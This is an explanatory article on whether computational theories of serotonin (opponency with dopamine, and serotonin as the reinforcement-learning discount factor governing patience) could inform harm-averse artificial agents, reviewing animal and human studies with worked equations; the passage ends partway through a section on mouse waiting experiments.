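# Can computational theories of serotonin help in building harm-averse reinforcement learning agents?

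## What are serotonin, reinforcement learning and harm aversion?

Serotonin is a signalling molecule that the body makes from tryptophan, an amino acid in food. Most of it works outside the brain, where it regulates blood pressure and the movement of the gut. Inside the brain it is a neuromodulator, meaning that cells release it over wide areas and it does more than excite or inhibit other neurons. Common antidepressants act on it. Researchers have linked it to punishment, patience and holding back from action, and several have expressed these links in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the study of how a learner discovers by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

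Engineers use the same mathematics to train game-playing programs and robots. A theory of serotonin expressed in this mathematics is therefore, in principle, a design for one part of an artificial agent. Whether that part would make an agent more averse to harm depends on what the theories claim, how good the evidence for them is, and what "harm" means.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called an agent. At each step it observes a state (such as a robot's position or the light that a rat can see), takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. A punishment is a negative reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

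A good policy has to look further than the next reward, so the agent needs an estimate of what each state leads to. This estimate is the state's value. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, define it as a discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

V(t) = E[ r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + … ]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and E means the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. A reward of 10 that is five steps away adds 5.9 to the value of the present state if γ is 0.9, but only 0.3 if γ is 0.5.

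An agent that took this definition literally would have to wait for all its future rewards before it could check a single prediction. There is a shortcut. If the estimates are right, the value of this moment equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next moment, on average. Any mismatch is an error that the agent can compute one step later:

δ(t) = r(t) + γ V(t+1) − V(t)

This is the temporal-difference prediction error. Suppose a light comes on and, one step later, a rat hears the click of a feeder. The rat's value estimates are 2 for the light and 5 for the click, γ is 0.9, and no food has arrived yet. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, so the light was a better sign than the rat had estimated. The rat then adds the error, multiplied by a learning rate, to its estimate for the light. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises from 2 to 2.25. If a shock worth −4 had come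 with the light, the error would have been −4 + 4.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the estimate would have dropped to 1.85.

A standard reinforcement learning agent adds rewards and punishments, such as food and shock, into a single total, so a large enough reward can offset any amount of pain.

### Dopamine, the model case

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced the temporal-difference method in the early 1980s, drawing on experiments with animals. In the 1990s, recordings of dopamine neurons in the monkey midbrain connected the method to biology again. Schultz and colleagues report that an unexpected drop of juice made the neurons fire in a short burst. After several days of training in which a light came before the juice, the neurons fired the burst in response to the light and no longer to the juice. When the juice did not come, firing fell below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due. A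 temporal-difference error behaves the same way. Each response appeared in between 55 and 80 percent of the dopamine neurons.

The match between dopamine activity and prediction errors was only a correlation until a later experiment tested whether it was causal. The experiment relied on blocking, an effect in which a rat that already knows that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound added to the light, because the food is no surprise. When Steinberg and colleagues used optogenetics to activate rats' dopamine neurons in such a task, the rats did learn about the added cue. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, treat this as the key causal confirmation. They also note that the theory has trouble explaining why many dopamine neurons do not carry the error at all, and why dopamine contributes to some learning that involves no reward or punishment.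 More recently, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reported that mice learn more from each reward the longer the gap since the last one, so fitting more trials into an hour does not increase learning, contrary to the standard model's prediction. Despite these problems, dopamine researchers have a shared equation to debate.

Researchers do not agree on what serotonin computes. In the monkey recordings, puffs of air to the hand and drops of saline in the mouth failed to set off dopamine bursts, which left open the question of what signals punishment. One influential proposal, opponency, is that serotonin carries the punishment half of the prediction error. Other proposals tie it to the discount factor, and so to patience, or to behavioural inhibition. Recordings have not settled which is right. In *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying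 cognitive flexibility*, the response of mouse serotonin neurons to outcomes most closely resembled an unsigned error, which gives the size of a surprise but not whether it was good or bad. Harkin, Grossman and colleagues (2025), in *A prospective code for value in the serotonin system*, conclude that theories built on reward, surprise, salience or uncertainty each explain only some of the activity of serotonin neurons.

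### The dorsal raphe nucleus

Most of the forebrain's serotonin comes from the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of cells on the midline of the brainstem. *An Update on the Role of Serotonin and its Interplay with Dopamine* (2017) reports that it contains around 160,000 serotonin neurons in humans. In rodents these neurons fire slowly and regularly, once or twice a second, and their fibres reach the cortex, the amygdala (a region important for fear) and the dopamine neurons. The computational theories are appealing partly because a small group of cells that reaches the whole forebrain seems well suited to carrying a single learning signal.

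Between one and two thirds of the neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus make no serotonin, according to Braden and Castro (2025), in *The role of dorsal raphe nucleus neuropeptides in reward and aversion*, and many of those that do also release glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. The serotonin neurons also behave differently depending on where they are and where they project, so a claim that serotonin increased is incomplete unless it specifies where. Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki (2021), in *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations*, review an experiment in which an aversive stimulus lowered activity in the serotonin neurons that project to the orbitofrontal cortex and raised it in those that project to the central amygdala. Both groups responded positively to reward. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* describes animal experiments in which activating dorsal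 raphe serotonin neurons had rewarding effects, while manipulating those in a second cluster, the median raphe nucleus, had aversive effects.

### How researchers study serotonin

In people, researchers mostly study serotonin by changing its levels and observing behaviour. One method, tryptophan depletion, lowers serotonin by withholding its raw material from the diet. *The Influence of Serotonin on Fear Learning* (Hindi Attar, Finckh and Büchel, 2012) combined depletion with brain scanning. Depleted volunteers had weaker bodily reactions to cues that warned of something unpleasant, and weaker learning signals in the amygdala. Because depletion lowers serotonin throughout the brain for some hours, it can show that serotonin affects a behaviour but not where or when it acts. The results also conflict. In some studies depletion weakened the link that people drew between past actions and punishment,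 while in others it made them better at predicting bad outcomes.

A single dose of an SSRI, such as citalopram or escitalopram, has two opposing effects on serotonin. The drug blocks the transporter that carries released serotonin back into the cell, so each released molecule lasts longer. But serotonin also builds up around the cell bodies in the raphe and activates autoreceptors, which are receptors on the serotonin neurons themselves. These slow the neurons' firing, so the cells release less serotonin. The net effect may differ between brain regions. With weeks of treatment the autoreceptors lose their sensitivity, which is one explanation for why antidepressants take time to work.

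Measurements of the net effect on serotonin disagree. In *measuring endogenous changes in serotonergic neurotransmission* (2012), brain scans of people who had taken citalopram were consistent with a drop in cortical serotonin. But *Serotonin is a Common Thread Linking Different Classes of Antidepressants* measured serotonin directly in mice and found that every antidepressant tested, including escitalopram, raised it outside the cells. Dose may explain part of the disagreement, since some animal experiments have used far higher doses than a patient would take.

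Dopamine further complicates the effects of SSRIs. In *Direct serotonin release in humans shapes aversive learning and inhibition*, Colwell, Tagomori and colleagues (2024) point out that when an SSRI blocks the usual transporter, dopamine neurons take up serotonin through their own and later release the two together. They cite studies in which SSRIs raised people's sensitivity to reward, lowered it while raising sensitivity to loss, or lowered both. *Dissociable effects of acute SSRI (escitalopram) on executive, learning and emotional functions* compared a single 20-milligram dose of escitalopram with a placebo in 66 healthy volunteers. The drug made people worse at learning but better at stopping an action already under way. It is safest to read any such result as an effect of the drug, without assuming whether serotonin rose or fell. Colwell and colleagues instead used low doses of fenfluramine,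 which avoids the feedback loop because it makes neurons release serotonin whether or not they are firing. In animals, it raises serotonin much more than the SSRI fluoxetine does at similar doses.

Animal experiments can measure the timing and location of serotonin activity. Electrodes detect single spikes, but for a long time researchers had to rely on the shape and rate of the spikes to guess which cells made serotonin, and they often guessed wrong. Photo-tagging has largely solved this problem. Researchers genetically modify serotonin neurons to respond to light, and count a cell as serotonergic only if a flash makes it fire almost at once. Recording cannot establish that the firing causes the behaviour, or even that it changes serotonin levels downstream. *Cognitive engagement induces area-specific fingerprints of dopamine, acetylcholine, serotonin, glutamate and GABA* found the same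 serotonin levels in the prefrontal cortex and striatum during a task as at rest, although raphe neurons are known to change their firing when animals expect or receive rewards.

Fluorescent sensors partly close that gap. A sensor is a protein that glows when serotonin binds to it, and an optical fibre in the brain region being studied detects the glow within milliseconds. The animal's movement can produce false signals, so careful researchers repeat the recording with a protein that glows regardless of serotonin. Like electrodes, sensors show only correlations with behaviour.

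To test what serotonin neurons cause, researchers use optogenetics, which switches chosen neurons on or off with light. The results depend heavily on which neurons the genetic method targets. When one group targeted raphe cells through a gene called Pet-1, mice found the stimulation highly rewarding, but most of the effect came from glutamate. Several groups that targeted the gene for the serotonin transporter found no reward. The results also depend on timing. In *Serotonergic control of valence processing in amygdalo-striaterminalis circuits*, switching on serotonin fibres in the central amygdala disrupted the coding of good and bad during a stimulus but improved it afterwards. Stimulation with light also drives many cells at once, in a pattern they may never produce on their own.

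### Pavlovian and instrumental control

Behaviour that looks like a decision to avoid harm can come from either Pavlovian or instrumental control. A Pavlovian response is a built-in reaction to a prediction. Pavlov's animals salivated at a signal for food, and a frightened animal freezes at a signal for pain, whether or not freezing helps. Instrumental learning depends on the consequences of actions. Edward Thorndike's cats, given puzzles to solve, repeated actions that had brought a good result and stopped those that had not.

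The two usually agree, which makes them hard to tell apart, but they can conflict. For example, a tone might sound in a rat's cage five seconds before a shock, and pressing a lever in that time cancels the shock. The instrumental solution is to press the lever. But a rat that expects a shock tends to freeze, which stops it from pressing the lever, so the more strongly it predicts the shock, the more likely it is to receive it. People have a milder bias of this sort and respond more slowly to an aversive stimulus than to a rewarding one, as *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates* notes.

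The distinction affects how to interpret the serotonin literature. If a drug makes the rat press the lever less, it may have impaired the rat's learning about the lever or increased its freezing. Badripour and Kim (2026), in *Causal links between serotonin dynamics and cued fear learning*, review experiments that measure fear by freezing. These experiments provide evidence about Pavlovian control but don't show how well the same animal would learn to escape. The agent in the equations above is purely instrumental and has no reflexes unless a designer adds them.

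### Four meanings of harm aversion

"Harm aversion" can refer to at least four dispositions, and an agent may have one without the others.

An agent can learn to avoid punishment to itself using only the basic equations of reinforcement learning. If the robot loses ten points for each collision, it learns to steer around the shelves.

Avoiding risk concerns the spread of outcomes. Suppose one route always earns 1 point, while another is equally likely to earn 12 or lose 10. Both average 1 point, so a robot that maximises value is indifferent between them. To prefer the safe route, it needs a risk-sensitive objective, which is a goal that depends on the spread or the worst outcomes as well as the average.

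Whether the robot learns to avoid harming others depends on whether its feedback reflects that harm. If the robot crushes a worker's hand and neither a sensor nor a supervisor deducts points, the injury does not affect what the robot learns. Raising the penalty for the robot's own collisions with shelves would not change this.

Avoiding irreversible acts means keeping options open. The robot might shred the only copy of a document with no immediate penalty, no uncertainty about the outcome and nobody hurt that day. It takes the loss into account only if it can foresee a later penalty, and discounting shrinks that penalty. With γ at 0.9, a penalty of 100 points thirty steps ahead counts as about 4 points now.

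Serotonin research has covered some of these dispositions more than others. Doya and colleagues hypothesise that serotonin signals how much time and resource an animal has available. They list risk taking, response to threat and social decisions as separate behaviours it might alter, but they don't list irreversible acts. They expect more serotonin to go with safer bets, coping with threats instead of freezing, and cooperation.

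## Is serotonin the brain's punishment signal?

The theory of opponency deals with the simplest kind of harm aversion, in which an animal learns to avoid being punished. According to the theory, dopamine signals outcomes that are better than predicted, and serotonin signals outcomes that are worse. *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (Daw, Kakade and Dayan, 2002) turned this idea into equations. In its model, serotonin carries a fast signal about punishment and a slow signal about reward, so "punishment signal" describes only part of serotonin's role.

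### Why two chemicals?

The idea predates the model, going back to 1983, when Bill Deakin proposed that serotonin from the dorsal raphe nucleus makes animals avoid threats, while dopamine makes them approach rewards. Most of the evidence came from drugs. Depleting serotonin had effects much like those of amphetamine, which releases dopamine. Drugs that stimulate serotonin receptors suppressed feeding and working for rewards, both of which dopamine promotes.

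Daw and colleagues add a reason based on how neurons fire. A dopamine neuron signals a negative prediction error by firing more slowly, but its firing rate cannot fall below zero. If it fires 4 times a second at rest, it can jump to 40 for a large positive error but drop by only 4 for even the largest negative error. Daw and colleagues knew of no evidence that other brain regions could detect such small dips. A second group of neurons that fires faster when things go badly would solve this problem.

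### Measuring reward against the average

The standard definition of value discounts later rewards, which keeps the sum from growing without limit when life has no natural end. Daw and colleagues use a different method, which machine learning researchers had developed for tasks that go on indefinitely. It drops the discount factor and subtracts from every reward the average reward per step, written r̄:

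V(t) = E[ (r(t) − r̄) + (r(t+1) − r̄) + (r(t+2) − r̄) + … ]

The prediction error changes to match:

δ(t) = r(t) − r̄(t) + V(t+1) − V(t)

The animal has to estimate the average as it goes along, which it can do with a running average, moving the estimate a small fraction of the way towards each new reward. If the estimate is 0.2 and the fraction is 1 percent, a reward of 1 raises the estimate to 0.208. The estimate therefore changes slowly, while the rest of the error changes from moment to moment.

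Punishment enters in the same way. If a(t) is the punishment at time t and ā is the average punishment per step, the full error is:

δ(t) = r(t) − r̄(t) − a(t) + ā(t) + V(t+1) − V(t)

The average punishment has a plus sign because an animal that is used to being hurt is better off than usual when nothing hurts.

Suppose a rat has been earning an average reward of 0.2 per step and has never been shocked. It then receives a shock of size 1, without warning and without food. The rat expects the same future after the shock as before, so the two values cancel. The error is 0 − 0.2 − 1 + 0 = −1.2. The shock contributes −1, and missing the usual reward contributes −0.2.

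That extra 0.2 does not make the rat more averse to shocks than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. The model subtracts it at every step, whatever the rat does, so it cannot change which of two equally quick actions is better. But it penalises slow actions, because each additional step subtracts another 0.2.

### Fast and slow signals

Daw and colleagues then divide the error between the two chemicals. The only firm requirement is that dopamine's signal minus serotonin's signal should equal the full error. They choose the following division:

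| | Fast signal | Slow signal |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Outcome better than predicted | Average punishment |
| Serotonin | Outcome worse than predicted | Average reward |

In the rat example, dopamine's signal is 0 and serotonin's is 1.2, which is 1 for the shock plus 0.2 for the average reward. But real dopamine neurons pause when an expected reward fails to arrive, so Daw and colleagues let each chemical carry a small share of the other's fast signal. With an 80–20 split, dopamine's signal would be −0.2 and serotonin's 1.0, and dopamine minus serotonin would still be −1.2.

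Surprisingly, the slow serotonin signal in this model rises during a run of rewards, when a simple punishment signal should be low. It still opposes dopamine, because the animal subtracts the average reward from each new reward. Daw and colleagues use this to explain an old observation. If a hungry person is given one piece of cereal after another, the pleasure is strongest at the start and then settles to a lower level. When the cereal stops, the person is upset for a while. In the model, the average is near zero at the start, so each piece produces a large positive error. As the average builds up, the error shrinks. When the cereal stops, the error is negative until the average has faded.

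The slow dopamine signal was proposed to explain why dopamine rises when animals receive shocks to the feet, a finding from several laboratories that is hard to reconcile with a pure reward signal. The laboratories used microdialysis, which collects fluid from the brain through a probe and is too slow to detect brief changes. The rise they measured makes sense if slow dopamine tracks the average punishment.

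*What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a later version of opponency, proposed by Cools and colleagues, in which slow serotonin tracks the average *punishment* and makes an animal act less vigorously when actions tend to end badly. This version and the earlier one have the same fast signal but make conflicting predictions about serotonin during a long run of good or bad luck.

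Daw and colleagues also consider keeping two estimates of value, one for good outcomes and one for bad, as some artificial agents now do. Suppose a light predicts food and has a value of 5, and then the food stops coming. An agent with one estimate lowers it to 0, while an agent with two can keep the 5 and learn a separate estimate of −5. Both agents stop expecting food. If the negative estimate later fades to −3, the light regains a value of 2 with no new training. Animals show this kind of spontaneous recovery.

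### How speculative the model was

In 2002 there was little direct evidence that serotonin neurons respond to punishment, and Daw and colleagues described the fast punishment signal as speculation. Their best evidence came from serotonin neurons that project to the spinal cord, not the forebrain. Painful stimuli briefly and weakly excited between a quarter and a half of those neurons.

Some findings already fitted the theory badly. In one experiment, depleting rats' serotonin impaired their learning to fear a place where they had been shocked, but improved their learning to fear a specific cue for the shock. Losing the fast punishment signal should, if anything, have made the cue harder to learn about. Daw and colleagues suggest that the slow signals may matter more for learning about places, but they admit that their model would need to be extended to explain the result.

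The model can also accommodate results that seem to contradict it. When monkeys learned that a stimulus meant no reward would come, and then saw that stimulus by itself, the model predicted a positive error at the time when the reward would usually have been missing. Dopamine neurons showed no burst of firing then. Daw and colleagues attributed the error to a dip in serotonin instead, but acknowledged that they had no compelling justification for this. The equations constrain only the difference between the dopamine and serotonin signals, so recordings of dopamine alone can rarely refute the model, and testing it requires recordings of serotonin too.

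### Serotonin neurons respond to both reward and punishment

Photo-tagging made such recordings possible. *Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales* (Cohen, Amoroso and Uchida, 2015) reports an experiment in which thirsty mice learned that one smell was followed by a drop of water and another by a puff of air to the face. In some sessions, a third smell was followed by nothing. Each smell lasted a second, and the outcome came a second later. The trials were grouped in blocks, usually of ten, so a mouse had more than a minute of water trials followed by more than a minute of air-puff trials. In a separate test, mice reliably chose water alone over water with a puff, which confirmed that the puffs were unpleasant.

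Cohen and colleagues recorded 149 neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus and identified 29 of them as serotonergic. Air puffs excited 22 of the 29 and inhibited 6, usually for less than half a second. This is weaker evidence for a punishment signal than it appears, because the smell that predicted water also excited 15 of the same 29 neurons and inhibited only 2. The neurons that responded most to the smell also tended to respond most to the air puff, with a correlation of 0.60. So the experiment did not reveal separate sets of serotonin neurons for good and bad events.

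The responses to the smells are harder to explain with the model than the responses to the puffs. A serotonin neuron that signals punishment errors should come to respond to the smell that predicts an air puff, just as dopamine neurons came to respond to the light before the juice. In the 23 neurons with enough data to compare, average firing was highest for the water smell, lower for the neutral smell and lowest for the air puff smell, which is the reverse of what the model predicts.

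The strong response to the puffs is less decisive evidence. A perfectly predicted puff should produce no prediction error, but most dopamine neurons in the same task also responded to predicted water, so the mice's predictions may have been imperfect. Cohen and colleagues could not tell whether the serotonin neurons were responding to the puff's unpleasantness or just to a sudden touch on the face. They thought relief at the end of the puff was unlikely to explain the response, because it came too soon.

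Cohen and colleagues also used the blocks to test the slow signals. Between trials, 7 of the 29 serotonin neurons fired faster in the water blocks and 5 fired faster in the air puff blocks. They repeated the comparison with quinine, a bitter liquid, as the punishment, so that the reward and the punishment were both tastes. Of 21 new neurons, 6 fired faster in the water blocks and 2 in the quinine blocks. In a further experiment with three sizes of reward, 5 of the 13 neurons they reported fired steadily faster as the reward got larger, and the other 8 fired steadily slower.

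Slow serotonin activity therefore tracks how good or bad the surroundings are, which is one of the model's more original predictions, but different neurons track it in opposite directions. On average, firing was higher in the better blocks, which slightly favours the 2002 version over that of Cools and colleagues. The model's prediction that slow dopamine tracks average punishment did worse. If it were right, dopamine neurons' background firing should have risen during the air puffs, but none of the 28 that Cohen and colleagues recorded in the same task changed its background firing between blocks.

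Cohen and colleagues concluded that their results do not fit the idea that serotonin neurons send the opposite signal to dopamine neurons. They left open whether serotonin neurons in the median raphe nucleus do. They also did not know which brain areas each recorded neuron projected to, so a mixed population in the dorsal raphe nucleus might still send a purer signal to a particular area.

### Reward lowers serotonin in the nucleus accumbens

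One such target is the nucleus accumbens, which receives both dopamine and serotonin. It is part of the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain that helps animals learn which actions and cues lead to reward. Wu Tsai Neuro, the Stanford institute that supported the research, describes two rival ideas about how the chemicals interact there. In one, they cooperate, with dopamine handling immediate rewards and serotonin handling long-term benefits. In the other, they oppose each other.

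*Opponent control of reinforcement by striatal dopamine and serotonin* (Cardozo Pinto, Pomrenze et al., 2025) tested these ideas in mice bred to let researchers record and control the dopamine and serotonin systems in the same animal. The mice learned that a tone and a light came before sugar water. When the sugar water arrived, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose and serotonin fell.

The researchers then used optogenetics to interfere with these responses. The Transmitter's *Dopamine gas pedal and serotonin brake team up to accelerate learning* reports that mice failed to learn the task when the researchers dampened the dopamine neurons and stimulated the serotonin neurons at the same time. Changing only one of the two systems weakened learning but did not prevent it. Cardozo Pinto's (2023) doctoral thesis on the same work, *Convergent dopamine and serotonin reward signals govern associative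 learning*, reports that artificially producing both the rise in dopamine and the fall in serotonin was enough to teach mice a new link between a cue and a reward, but producing only one of these changes was not.

These experiments provide stronger evidence of opposition than recordings can, because they show that a fall in serotonin contributes to learning. They leave some doubt about how it contributes. In a control experiment, mice drank less sugar water when the researchers manipulated both systems. Cardozo Pinto takes this to mean that the mice enjoyed the sugar less and so had less to learn from. Serotonin might reduce the reward r(t) in the equations, the error, or the rate at which the animal learns from the error. Any of these would make the mouse learn more slowly about sugar water.

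### The cells that receive both signals

A second study, *Dopamine and serotonin inversely modulate D2 medium spiny neurons* (Cardozo Pinto, Guo and colleagues, 2026), traced the opposition to particular cells in the striatum. Most neurons there belong to one of two types, named after their dopamine receptors. Dopamine excites D1 neurons, which promote reward-seeking, and inhibits D2 neurons, which restrain it. The researchers mapped the serotonin receptors on both types in mice and found that D2 neurons had more of the kinds that excite a cell.

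The researchers next added dopamine and serotonin separately to slices of living brain tissue. Dopamine slowed the firing of D2 neurons, as expected. Serotonin sped up firing in a sample of 22 D2 neurons but did not significantly change it in 20 D1 neurons. When the researchers blocked two serotonin receptors, 5HT2a and 5HT2c, serotonin no longer excited the D2 neurons. In live mice, infusing escitalopram into the nucleus accumbens to raise serotonin also shifted the balance of active cells from D1 towards D2, although this experiment compared only five treated mice with three untreated ones.

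To find out whether this affects behaviour, the researchers used gene editing to disable the 5HT2c receptor in either D1 or D2 neurons of the nucleus accumbens. They measured how rewarding the mice found cocaine, which releases both dopamine and serotonin. On each of three days, each mouse spent 15 minutes on one side of a chamber after a salt water injection and 15 minutes on the other side after a cocaine injection. The dose was low enough that normal mice would develop little preference for the cocaine side. On the fifth day, each mouse could move freely between the two sides.

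Mice without the receptor in their D2 neurons spent more time on the cocaine side than control mice did, but disabling it in D1 neurons made no difference. This contrast makes a general side effect of the procedure unlikely, and the edited mice also moved normally before they received cocaine. The samples were small, with ten edited mice and eight controls in each comparison. The effect is probably not limited to cocaine. Cardozo Pinto and colleagues cite earlier studies in which serotonin, or drugs that act on the same family of receptors, made nicotine, alcohol, amphetamines and opioids less rewarding.

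### Do the two chemicals control each other?

Serotonin and dopamine might also oppose each other more directly, by suppressing each other's release, but the evidence is mixed. Serotonin can inhibit dopamine neurons in the midbrain, but Daw and colleagues also cite experiments in which raising serotonin in the nucleus accumbens raised dopamine there. According to *Neuromodulator regulation and emotions*, 5HT2c receptors reduce dopamine release in the upper part of the striatum, yet serotonin and dopamine can also act together to increase it. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* treats as an open question whether the raphe nuclei only inhibit the dopamine regions or are also inhibited by them.

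Recent optogenetic experiments in mice suggest that the dopamine and serotonin systems are largely independent in the striatum, at least over a few seconds. Activating dopamine neurons in the midbrain raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and left serotonin unchanged. Activating serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus greatly increased serotonin but produced only a faint fluctuation in dopamine, in time with the stimulation. If the systems are independent, dopamine and serotonin oppose each other mainly in the cells that receive them, such as the D2 neurons. This is consistent with the model of Daw and colleagues, which requires only that something downstream computes the difference between the two signals.

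Serotonin levels in the striatum also depend on more than the firing of serotonin neurons. Marx's *Acetylcholine Seizes Control of Serotonin Signaling* describes a study in which striatal neurons that make acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, triggered the release of serotonin nearby when they fired together. This may help explain why reward can lower serotonin in the nucleus accumbens even though many serotonin neurons in the raphe become more active in response to signs of reward. Alternatively, the serotonin neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens may behave differently from most of the others.

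### A brake on reward is not a punishment signal

In comments published by Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology, Cardozo Pinto compares dopamine to a gas pedal for reward learning and serotonin to a brake. The comparison describes the two studies' findings well, but those findings don't show that serotonin signals punishment.

Suppose food produces an error of 1, and serotonin acts as a brake by halving it to 0.5. The animal still learns to approach the food, but more slowly. If the animal presses a lever and receives a shock, the brake has no reward to act on, so the error is 0 and the animal learns nothing. With a punishment signal, the error would be −1 and the animal would learn to stop pressing the lever. An animal with only the brake would be less keen on rewards but no better at avoiding harm to itself.

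A signal that counts against reward is easy to confuse with a punishment signal because a standard agent adds rewards and punishments into a single total, where losing a reward of 1 is the same as suffering a punishment of 1. If the brain also worked this way, any signal that counted against reward would count as punishment. Some behavioural evidence supports this idea. Daw and colleagues cite findings that animals have one general system for bad outcomes, which both pain and the absence of an expected reward can activate. Those findings do not establish whether serotonin drives that system, and neither the sugar water task nor the cocaine test involved any punishment.

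A direct test would measure serotonin in the nucleus accumbens while mice learn to avoid a shock. If serotonin is a punishment signal there, it should rise in response to an unexpected shock and, after training, to the cue that predicts the shock. Blocking the rise should make the mice worse at learning to avoid the shock, and producing it artificially should make them avoid a harmless place. The recordings by Cohen and colleagues support only the first of these predictions, and only for cell bodies in the raphe, where the response did not move to the cue.

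Studies of people have not found a neat opposition between dopamine and serotonin either. *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning* (Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues, 2013) compared L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, with the SSRI citalopram. The drugs had different but not opposite effects on learning from reward and punishment. This is weak evidence against opponency, because a single dose of citalopram has an uncertain effect on serotonin. A later review of human experiments, *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, also concludes that dopamine and serotonin alter distinct processes.

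Boureau and Dayan responded to the mixed evidence by adding a second axis to the theory, from vigorous action to inhibition, alongside the one from reward to punishment. Others have proposed a different signal, such as Harkin and colleagues' prospective code for value. The best-supported claim about serotonin and dopamine is currently that, in the nucleus accumbens of mice, serotonin limits how strongly a reward reinforces what came before it. This is a narrower claim than the one Daw and colleagues made.

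## Does serotonin make animals patient?

In the theory of opponency, serotonin is part of the error that an animal learns from. Kenji Doya, a computational neuroscientist, proposed instead that serotonin sets the discount factor, which determines how far ahead the animal looks. If so, more serotonin should make an animal more patient, meaning more willing to keep waiting or working for a delayed reward.

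The idea came from a practical problem with robots. Doya (1999), in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, pointed out that engineers had to tune a few numbers in each learning program by trial and error for every task, which kept most learning robots of the time in the laboratory. Animals adjust to new surroundings without such help, so Doya concluded that the brain must tune these numbers itself. Doya suggested that four chemicals with widespread connections are responsible: dopamine carries the prediction error, serotonin sets the discount factor, noradrenaline sets how random the animal's choices are, and acetylcholine sets the learning rate. The full proposal was published in 2002.

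### How the discount factor changes a choice

Suppose a rat can have 1 unit of food now or 3 units after ten steps. The delayed food is worth 3 × γ¹⁰. If γ is 0.85, that comes to 0.59, and the rat should take the single unit. If γ is 0.95, it comes to 1.80, and the rat should wait. The choice changes when γ passes about 0.90, even though the food is the same and the rat has learned nothing new.

A high discount factor (γ) also has drawbacks, so a brain might need to adjust it. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, part of an online textbook from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), notes that predictions about the distant future take longer to learn. They also involve larger numbers. An agent that earns 1 unit of reward per step has a value of about 1/(1 − γ), which is about 7 when γ is 0.85 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Differences between such large values can swamp the reward the agent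 has just received. As a rule of thumb, if the goal is n steps away, γ should be about 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 for a goal ten steps away.

The discount factor applies to punishments too. With γ at 0.95 instead of 0.9, a penalty of 100 points thirty steps ahead counts as 21 points instead of 4. If Doya's proposal is right, serotonin should make an animal give more weight to harm it would suffer far in the future, as well as making it more patient for food. Almost all the experiments have used delayed rewards, so the prediction about harm has had much less testing.

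### Tests in people

Schweighofer, Bertin and colleagues (2008), in *Low-Serotonin Levels Increase Delayed Reward Discounting in Humans*, changed the amount of tryptophan in volunteers' diets and had them choose repeatedly between small early rewards and larger late ones. They fitted a learning model to the choices. With low serotonin, people discounted delayed rewards more steeply but learned the values of the options at the same speed. Doya's proposal predicts this, because it assigns the learning rate to a different chemical.

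Serotonin may shift the balance between brain circuits that predict rewards over different timescales, without changing the discount factor of any one circuit. In *Serotonin Differentially Regulates Short- and Long-Term Prediction of Rewards*, Tanaka and colleagues (2007) scanned twelve people's brains on three days, at least a week apart, while they made similar choices. Before each scan, the volunteers had a drink with no tryptophan, a standard amount, or more than four times that amount. Low serotonin strengthened activity related to short-term prediction in the lower part of the striatum, and high serotonin strengthened activity related to long-term prediction in the upper part.

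A larger study found no effect. *No evidence for the involvement of serotonin or the 5-HTTLPR genotype* (2019) first tested 611 people for a link between discounting and a variant of the serotonin transporter gene. Ninety of them then took part in a double-blind experiment, receiving a tryptophan-depleting drink, a drink with extra tryptophan and a balanced drink on different occasions. Neither the gene nor the drinks affected how steeply people discounted. The researchers suspect that the length of the delays explains the result. Their conclusion covers delays of days, weeks or months, which participants do not experience during an experiment, and they suggest that serotonin matters more for delays of seconds.

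Another depletion experiment fits this explanation. In *Serotonin depletion induces 'waiting impulsivity' on the human four-choice serial reaction time task*, volunteers with depleted serotonin more often responded before the signal they had to wait for, but their answers to a questionnaire about delayed rewards did not change. In the equations, the discount factor γ applies equally to delays a person reads about and delays they live through, so serotonin cannot be setting a single γ for every decision.

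Tanaka and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on delayed punishment. People with low serotonin were slower to learn which of their actions had led to a punishment when the punishment was delayed. They explained this with a memory trace, a fading record of recent actions that lets a later outcome correct an earlier choice. If the record fades by half at each step, an action five steps back receives 3 percent of the correction. If it keeps nine tenths of its strength at each step, the same action receives 59 percent. People with more tryptophan in their blood had longer traces for choices that ended badly. The length of the trace affects how an animal assigns blame after an outcome, whereas the discount factor affects how much it weighs outcomes still to come. A longer trace might be just as useful as a higher discount factor for an agent that has to learn from delayed injuries.

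### Mice wait longer

Recordings in animals first linked serotonin neurons to waiting. In one experiment, the neurons fired faster while rats waited for food or water. *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin* (Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2018) cites two studies in which 79 and 90 percent of the serotonin neurons stayed active during a wait, although only the second identified the cells by photo-tagging. When researchers used drugs to silence serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, rats gave up sooner.

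The same laboratory, which Doya leads, then used optogenetics to test the opposite change. A mouse pokes its nose into one hole until it hears a tone, then goes to a second hole and keeps its nose there until a food pellet drops. On a quarter of the trials no pellet comes, and the researchers measure how long the mouse waits before it gives up. A brief flash of blue light activates the serotonin neurons, which remain active until a flash of yellow light turns them off. On control trials the mouse gets only yellow light. In the first experiment, published in 2014, the pellet came after 3, 6 or 9 seconds, and activating the neurons made the mice wait about 30 percent longer.

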